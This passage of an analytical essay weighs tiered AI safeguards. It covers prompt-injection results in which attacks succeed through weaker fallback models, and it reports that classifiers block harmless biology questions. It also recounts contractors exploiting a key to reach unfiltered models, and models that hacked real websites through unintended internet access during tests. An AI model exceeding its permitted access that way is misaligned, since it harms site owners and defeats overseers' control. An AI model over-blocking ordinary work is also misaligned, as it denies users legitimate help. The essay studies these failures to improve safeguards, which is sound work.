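Strict safeguards can expose a model's own users to a different danger. In a prompt injection attack, someone attacks the user by hiding an instruction in material that the user's AI agent will read, such as an email. The agent then follows the instruction as if it came from the user.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against two versions of an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Each version made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Fable's ordinary classifiers were on, so Opus 4.8 answered whenever the cyber classifier fired.

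| | Original attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Fable 5.1's requests that Opus 4.8 answered | 95% | About 64% |
| Attacks on Fable 5.1 that succeeded, including fallback | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Successful attacks when Fable 5.1 answered directly | 0 of 369 | 0 of 2,826 |
| Attacks on Sonnet 5 that succeeded | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 therefore came through the fallback model. For the stronger attacker, the figures imply that about 89% of attacks worked once Opus 4.8 was answering (0.5687 ÷ 0.64). In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the programmer and blogger paddo (2026) points out that the requests that look most dangerous go to the model least able to resist them.

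The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the two models, because the classifiers decided which requests each one received, and those left to Fable may have been easier to resist. In a separate benchmark of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time when a fallback model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. But in web browsing tests, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through a fallback.

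Another Anthropic defence screens what an agent reads for hidden instructions. It cut the stronger attacker's success rate in the coding test to 12.80% against Anthropic's best public model, slightly below the 15.76% for Sonnet 5 with the same protection. Without this defence, the best public model was more vulnerable in these tests than the cheaper, less restricted Sonnet 5.

A developer that uses tiers therefore has to test the whole product, including the model that takes over after a block. This fallback model needs to be weak enough at hacking to give attackers little help, but robust enough to protect ordinary users. Older models are more likely to meet the first requirement than the second. Stopping the task instead of handing it over would be safer but would lose more work.

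Fallback can also make a system slightly more likely to help with misuse. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks scored a little worse than Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's automated audit of model behavior, because the older models it falls back to answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Those answers may be less useful to an attacker, so a higher rate of harmful answers doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

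### Eleven months without filters for contractors

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. Its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on these conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with such classifiers, until April 2026.

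About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even someone with the basic skills CB-1 describes. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. A setting meant for internal use caused the problem by switching off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed it.

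Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the testing conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few involved biology that could be used for good or harm.

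Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is plausible, but the review depended on one model's ability to recognise dangerous biology, and staff read only what it flagged. Anthropic also concluded that other failures of this kind were now more likely to exist without its knowledge. It raised its February estimate of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low."

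The gap closed in April 2026. That month, Anthropic learned of a separate problem only through an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

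Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes another problem that was discovered late. In three incidents, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during cybersecurity tests and hacked real websites, and the company found this only in a later review. Such failures can distort estimates of how well tiering works, because a researcher who assumed that every model always had its official safeguards would have counted 133 million unfiltered exchanges as protected.

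### How much ordinary work the safeguards block

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely by subject. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 before Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in August. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

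| Subject | Questions Fable 5's classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the test deliberately included many questions from sensitive fields. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could also be chance. But the classifiers blocked all 15 biology questions, which would have been unlikely if they blocked only 80% of such questions. Anthropic was deliberately blocking most biology at the time, so these blocks were not purely classifier errors.

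Long tasks are also more likely to run into a safeguard than short ones. If a classifier wrongly fires on a fraction *p* of turns, and each turn is independent, then:

chance of at least one false positive in a session of *n* turns = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If errors interrupt an average of one turn in 1,000, a 20-turn session has about a 2% chance of at least one interruption, and a 1,000-turn session has about a 63% chance. Similarly, when Anthropic had teams of Fable 5.1 agents rebuild software, a fallback model completed fewer than 1% of the turns, but 72% of the runs included at least one such turn. An interruption may hardly matter in a chat, but it can spoil hours of work in a long automated job.

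Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before. Part of that reduction comes from the looser rule on finding flaws in source code, so it doesn't mean that the classifiers became 60% more accurate. The percentage also doesn't show how many false positives remain. Anthropic's figure for biology, about 85% fewer fallbacks after the August update, has the same limitation.

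The usual tests of whether a model refuses too much would miss almost all of this blocked work. Anthropic tested its models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects and found that Fable 5 refused 0.01% and Fable 5.1 refused none, but it ran the test without the classifiers. A developer could truthfully report that its model almost never refuses a harmless request even if its safeguards block every question in a biology lesson.

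### The gap between Fable and Mythos on a coding test

Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, mechanical design and formal proofs. That gap equals about three and a half tasks, or 8% of Mythos's score. It is the clearest published measure of how much the safeguards reduce a model's usefulness.

Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is about twice its standard error and could be partly noise. But paddo quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened," and notes that the benchmark is not about cybersecurity. Since the footnote describes "earlier" safeguards, customers may now lose less.

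Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3%. This supports Mowshowitz's argument in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers should compare Fable with what they would otherwise have had. Anthropic was never going to sell Mythos to everyone, so without the safeguards people would have used Opus for all their requests, not just 5% of them. That argument is fair for most customers, but it doesn't help a biologist much, because at launch Fable 5 passed to Opus nearly all the work that a biologist would have bought it for.

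### Complaints from defenders

Security researchers complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force team, wrote that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related," even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, found that asking the model to write secure code could trigger the safeguards (both quoted in SC Media). The outside test, however, found that no textbook questions about computer security were blocked. The classifiers may be more likely to block practical work than general-knowledge questions, which would frustrate security professionals most.

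Blocks hinder defenders most during an attack. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to paddo, the company's incident responders found that AI guardrails could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Investigators have to examine the intruder's code and reconstruct the intruder's steps, so their requests can look much like the intruder's own. Waiting two days for an access application is tolerable in a normal week, but not while someone is stealing data.

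Frustrated customers may also switch to other models. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). If they move to models with weaker safeguards, Anthropic loses their business and can no longer see how they use AI.

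These are individual complaints, and nobody has published a survey of how much time defenders lost or how many attacks they were slower to stop. Anthropic reduced the blocks on defensive work in Fable 5.1, which suggests it thought the complaints had merit.

### Why the evidence is thinner than for drugs

Researchers who studied hydrocodone could use pharmacy records and Medicare claims, which no manufacturer controlled, but AI companies hold almost all the data on how people use their models. Outsiders can test a model's safeguards, as in the 120-question test, but they can't see who gave up after a block or whether a banned user returned under another name.

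Drug harms are also common enough to count. Researchers can compare even rates as low as 3 to 5 pregnancies per 1,000 isotretinoin users. If no biological attacks have used AI, nobody can calculate a rate for them, and their absence is weak evidence about the risk. When an event has not happened among *n* people, statisticians put the highest plausible rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. Even if the review of the contractors' conversations caught everything and none of the 50,000 people misused the models, the true rate could be as high as 6 in 100,000, or 600 people among 10 million users. Contractors doing paid work may also behave quite differently from the public.

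AI models change too quickly for the before-and-after methods that work for drugs. After Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, Anthropic changed its biology safeguards on August 7 and released Fable 5.1 on September 1. A researcher would have had 37 days of data under one set of biology rules, while studies of hydrocodone typically had about a year or more on each side of the rule change.

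AI developers have an advantage over drug regulators because they can easily give different customers different safeguards on the same day and record the results.

### Studies that could measure the effect

When a developer loosens a safeguard, it could give the looser version to a randomly chosen half of its customers a few weeks before the rest. Both groups would use the same model during the same news events. The developer could compare how often people in each group finished their work and how often investigators, who did not know which group an account belonged to, confirmed misuse. Requests for help with weapons would stay blocked in both groups, so the study would cover only the borderline work that developers already disagree about.

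Such a study could produce good evidence on blocked work quickly, because false positives are common. Misuse would take far more accounts. Suppose that investigators confirm cyber misuse in 1 in 10,000 accounts under the looser rule and that the stricter rule halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

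With *p*₁ = 0.0001 and *p*₂ = 0.00005, each group would need about 470,000 accounts, which a large developer could manage. If the misuse happened in only 1 in 10 million accounts, each group would need about 470 million. Randomised rollouts could therefore measure the effect of safeguards on ordinary cybercrime, but not on biological catastrophes.

The results would also depend on where blocked attackers go. An attacker in the strict group might open a second account, switch to Opus or use another company's model. Assigning whole organisations to a group and tracking misuse across all of the company's models would deal with some of this. Companies would have to share data to detect attackers who move to a competitor.

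Anthropic already shares intelligence about particular attackers with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate. To calculate rates, researchers would also need to know how much people use each model. Suppose a developer confirmed 30 attacks and none involved its strictest model. That would be striking if the model handled half of all traffic. But if it handled only 5%, the expected number of cases would be 1.5, and there would be none about 22% of the time by chance. Useful records would also include which safeguards were active, whether a fallback model answered, and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. An independent body could hold the details so that the rates could be published without revealing to criminals what works.

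Anthropic's risk reports would be a natural place for some of these figures. But Mowshowitz points out that the August report left cyberattacks out of its main threat models, even though they are the kind of serious misuse with enough cases to count.

For biology, the most practical improvement may be to check that safeguards are running at all. A developer could test every route to its models, including those for contractors, by regularly sending harmless requests designed to trigger the classifiers. A daily check would probably have revealed the contractor gap in May 2025.

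## Choosing between per-model, uniform and per-user rules

Nobody has measured how much misuse tiering prevents, so people choose between rules mostly by argument. Some want each model's safeguards to match its capability. Others would apply one strict standard to everything a developer sells, put most restrictions on users, or give nearly everyone wide access. Hardly anyone holds a pure form of these views, and people who disagree loudly in public sometimes recommend similar rules.

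### Safeguards that follow each model's capability

Anthropic argues for tiering on the grounds that the strictest measures should go where the danger is greatest, and others in the industry agree. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, adds in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that thresholds work as "if-then" rules. A developer can decide today what it will do when a model gains a dangerous ability, without restricting models that don't have it yet.

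Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, warn against releasing every gain in capability to the public without restrictions, and also against locking down harmless systems out of worry about the strongest ones. Toh and Jain would let anyone download a small model, because a student learning how AI works rarely needs the most capable one. They score each system on capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest score decides the tier. A mediocre model that runs for long periods by itself could therefore be placed in the top tier, which only vetted organisations could use.

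Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar view of regulation. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, he called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomed proposals to exempt weaker ones entirely. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* would make finer distinctions by strengthening safeguards as uplift rises within a single tier.

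All of this depends on measuring capability well. Epoch AI found that developers give too little information about their biological tests, other than benchmarks, for readers to know what a score means. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a method for comparing companies' thresholds, but in biology the method could only identify missing evidence, not produce a minimum standard that policymakers could use.

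### One strict standard for the whole lineup

A developer that gives every model the same strict safeguards can't assign a model to a class with safeguards that are too loose. It also has only one set of rules to test and explain, and attackers gain nothing by switching to a cheaper model. Switching can help attackers when safeguards differ between models. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a test of how models handle dangerous biology questions, many of the models that seldom refused were older or smaller.

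Small models also catch up with larger ones. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) described the first of its fast Instant models that the company treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology. By July, the whole GPT-5.6 family was in the same class, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If smaller models will need strict safeguards within months anyway, a developer might save trouble by applying those safeguards from the start.

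Few prominent writers ask for identical filters on every model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) come closest in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A duty on the whole company would cover its small models too, but the company could still meet it with different filters on different models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had already cautioned against generic thresholds based on the developer, because a small company can build a powerful model, as DeepSeek did. That is a good objection to a law that covers only large companies, but it doesn't apply to a large company choosing a uniform rule for itself.

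The main difficulty is that people use small models for huge volumes of routine work, and a strict filter would interrupt much of it to prevent misuse that the models could barely help with.

### Restrictions on users more than models

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so might someone trying to make a virus that evades immunity. The wording of the question doesn't show which of them is asking. Attackers can exploit this by breaking an obviously harmful request into a series of ordinary-looking questions. Better defences against jailbreaks don't help, because the questions contain no trick to detect.

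Wybitul would sort answers into categories with different access requirements. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. Laboratory protocols for CRISPR gene editing might require an identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate.

The argument is most persuasive for requests that a model would otherwise refuse. A legitimate user can accept the refusal, as now, or get verified and receive the answer. This is safe only if the checks keep out nearly all attackers, since an insider or someone using a stolen account would get answers that a flat refusal withholds. Checks on questions that models currently answer are harder to justify, because they inconvenience people who had no problem before. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The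 rule would constantly affect virologists, but they are also the people most likely to have the certificate.

OpenAI gives another reason not to rely on a model's class alone. It argues that safeguards "cannot wait for a single future threshold" because people keep getting more out of existing models by giving them more computing time and better supporting software. Checking users is useful whichever model turns out to be dangerous. But it links users' names to their sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and it can exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates. It also can't restrain someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

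### Wide access with few restrictions

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that an American ban on strong open-weight models would mainly restrain people who obey it. An attacker could still get the same model elsewhere. Lambert also thinks people overrate the security of closed models. Outsiders got into Mythos during its most limited private trial, and jailbreaks keep appearing. Lambert writes that if a model is that dangerous, the only coherent choice is not to offer it through a directly accessible service.

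Lambert also worries about who gets to do science. *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert's follow-up on Fable 5's hidden safeguard, argues that science advances when many independent people test each other's ideas, which they can't do if a few companies control the best tools. In *Open Language Models*, an October lecture, Lambert (2026) listed four reasons people support open models: business interests, scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and freedom. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, shares the concern about power. He objected that Anthropic kept its best model for its own AI research while limiting everyone else's, and said that a company that wants AI to slow down should do the reverse.

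Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) adds the security argument that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. More than 270 organisations had signed this open letter by early August. The signatories include Interconnects, OpenAI and Google, though OpenAI and Google restrict their own strongest models. The letter concedes that open weights carry real risks.

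Amodei replies that wide access may help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if things went well. This argument seems right for pandemics but weaker for software, which defenders can patch. Lambert's point about leaks is also weaker than it seems, because a developer can cut off a few intruders but can't recall a public download. The point about bans is harder to answer, since a restriction prevents little if an equally good substitute is available.

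Lambert doesn't reject every control. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu accept that the security implications of open models near the frontier are worth monitoring, and Lambert thinks a global agreement could in principle cap what open models can do. Lambert also wanted Anthropic to create a programme to give academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards, which is a per-user rule close to what Wybitul proposes.

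### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when these positions conflict. A developer sells a small model and a large one. Each receives 1,000 harmful attempts and 1 million harmless requests on sensitive subjects. A successful attack does 100 units of harm to society, and blocking a harmless request does 0.01 units. An answer from the small model adds 0.001 to an attacker's chance of success, and an answer from the large model adds 0.02.

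The developer has two filters:

- The strict filter stops 95% of harmful attempts, so 50 get through. It blocks 5% of harmless requests, or 50,000, at a cost of 500 units.
- The light filter stops 60% of harmful attempts, so 400 get through. It blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, or 5,000, at a cost of 50 units.

For each model:

total loss = attempts that get through × uplift × cost of a success + harmless requests blocked × cost of a false block

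| Model and filter | Loss from attacks | Loss from false blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, light | 400 × 0.001 × 100 = 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Small, strict | 50 × 0.001 × 100 = 5 | 500 | 505 |
| Large, light | 400 × 0.02 × 100 = 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Large, strict | 50 × 0.02 × 100 = 100 | 500 | 600 |

The developer can now compare policies for the whole lineup:

- Light on the small model and strict on the large one: 90 + 600 = 690
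- Strict on both: 505 + 600 = 1,105
- Light on both: 90 + 850 = 940

Tiering the rules by model works best, even if attackers switch models. If all 950 attempts blocked on the large model moved to the small one, they would add only 38 units of loss. Removing all filters would bring the loss to 2,100 units, almost all of it from the large model. On the small model, the loss is 100 units with no filter, only slightly more than the 90 with a light one.

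Supporters of wide access would say that the uplift estimate of 0.02 is too high if attackers can download something just as good. If the large model's real uplift were only 0.001, the total loss would be 180 units with a light filter on both models and 200 with no filters, so the strict filter would be a waste. The example also does not count attacks that defenders prevent with the model's help.

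The result depends heavily on the cost of a success. On either model, the strict filter stops 350 more attempts than the light one and costs 450 units more in false blocks. It is worth using only if:

350 × uplift × cost of a success > 450

The strict filter is the better choice for the large model if a success causes more than about 64 units of harm, and for the small model if it causes more than about 1,286. Tiering is the best policy between those two values. Below both, the light filter is best for both models, and above both, the strict filter is.

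### If the small model is in the wrong class

So far the developer has known exactly how capable each model is. Now suppose there is a probability *q* that the small model is really as capable as the large one. With the light filter, its expected loss is:

90 × (1 − *q*) + 850 × *q* = 90 + 760*q*

With the strict filter, it is:

505 × (1 − *q*) + 600 × *q* = 505 + 95*q*

The two are equal when 665*q* = 415, so *q* ≈ 0.62. Below that value the light filter is the better choice, even if the developer thinks it more likely than not that it misjudged the small model.

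That tolerance nearly disappears if a success costs 1,000 units instead of 100. The light filter then costs 450 units if the class is right and 8,050 if it is wrong, compared with 550 and 1,500 for the strict filter:

450 + 7,600*q* = 550 + 950*q*

Now 6,650*q* = 100, so *q* ≈ 0.015. The developer has to be about 98.5% sure that the small model belongs in the lower class. A trial with eight to ten people in each group, like the one Anthropic ran in 2025, can't provide that much confidence.

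The case for tiering therefore depends on how often developers misclassify models and how bad the worst harm could be. It is fairly strong for ordinary cybercrime, where one attack usually does limited damage and developers can correct a mistake after seeing some misuse. It is much weaker for biological weapons. Attempts would be far rarer than 1,000 per million requests, which favours the light filter, but the harm could be large enough to outweigh that. Suppose a false block wastes $1 of someone's time, so that a unit is worth $100, and there is only one harmful attempt. The strict filter on the small model is still worth using if a successful attempt would cost more than about $129 million, and a pandemic could easily cost thousands of times that.

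The strict filter in the example blocks 5% of harmless requests, but a narrow filter for weapons requests should block far fewer. A developer can therefore put a narrow filter on every model and use broader ones only on the strongest, which is roughly what Anthropic does within CB-1.

Vetting makes the choice between tiered and uniform rules less important. Suppose 80% of harmless requests come from vetted users, who get the light filter, and 1% of attackers also pass the vetting. The loss from false blocks under a strict default is then 140 units per model instead of 500. The total loss is about 392 units with strict defaults on both models, and about 337 if everyone on the small model keeps the light filter. Tiering therefore reduces the loss by only about 55 units, compared with 415 without vetting.

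The 80% figure is generous, since today's programmes reach a far smaller share of users, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the checks. The result is also sensitive to how much harm a successful attack does. On the large model, vetting remains worthwhile until about 51% of attackers pass the checks if a successful attack does 100 units of harm, but only until about 5% pass if it does 1,000.

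### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Drug regulation has more to teach AI developers about who should make decisions, and how long they should last, than about limiting supply.

The clearest lesson from drug controls that still applies to AI is that someone other than the seller should be able to check a product's class, as HHS and the DEA do. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that when outsiders can't compare or audit thresholds, a company with weak ones pressures its rivals to follow. The paper's method would allow audits now, but enforcement would need an oversight body with real powers.

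Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify each system's tier. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence. The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear engineers can often calculate risks from past component failures, while AI developers rely mostly on expert judgment. An independent regulator would have to rely on expert judgment too. The disputes over cannabis and mifepristone also show that giving a decision to a government agency doesn't keep politics out of it.

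Lessons from limiting the physical supply of drugs mostly don't apply to models. Production quotas and pack limits make tablets scarcer, but a model's answer doesn't run out, and one person can send it to thousands of others. The warning about substitutes still applies, since a blocked attacker may turn to an open-weight model much as some OxyContin users turned to heroin.

An equally important difference is who gets hurt. A cancer patient can accept a drug's dangers in exchange for its benefits, and the FDA can weigh both for the same person, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus never accepted the risk. Leaflets and training also have some chance of working on patients, who usually want to avoid the harm they are warned about, whereas an attacker wants to cause it. Programmes such as iPLEDGE and the controls on GHB are closer to the AI case because they partly protect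 people other than the patient.

A virologist whose question to an AI model is blocked by mistake has much the same complaint as a patient who can't get a prescription filled, so REMS law's rule against undue burdens would transfer well to AI.

Finally, a drug like isotretinoin remains the same molecule for decades, so researchers can keep studying it and apply what they learn to future patients. An AI model may be replaced within months, so a first safety review at 18 months, which the law allows for a REMS, would come too late.

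Regular review still applies, with much shorter deadlines. A developer that restricts a model as a precaution could have to justify the restriction again within a few months or drop it, and review it quickly after any serious misuse. Lawmakers have begun to set short deadlines for reporting incidents. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours, while California and the EU's Code of Practice vary the deadline by severity.
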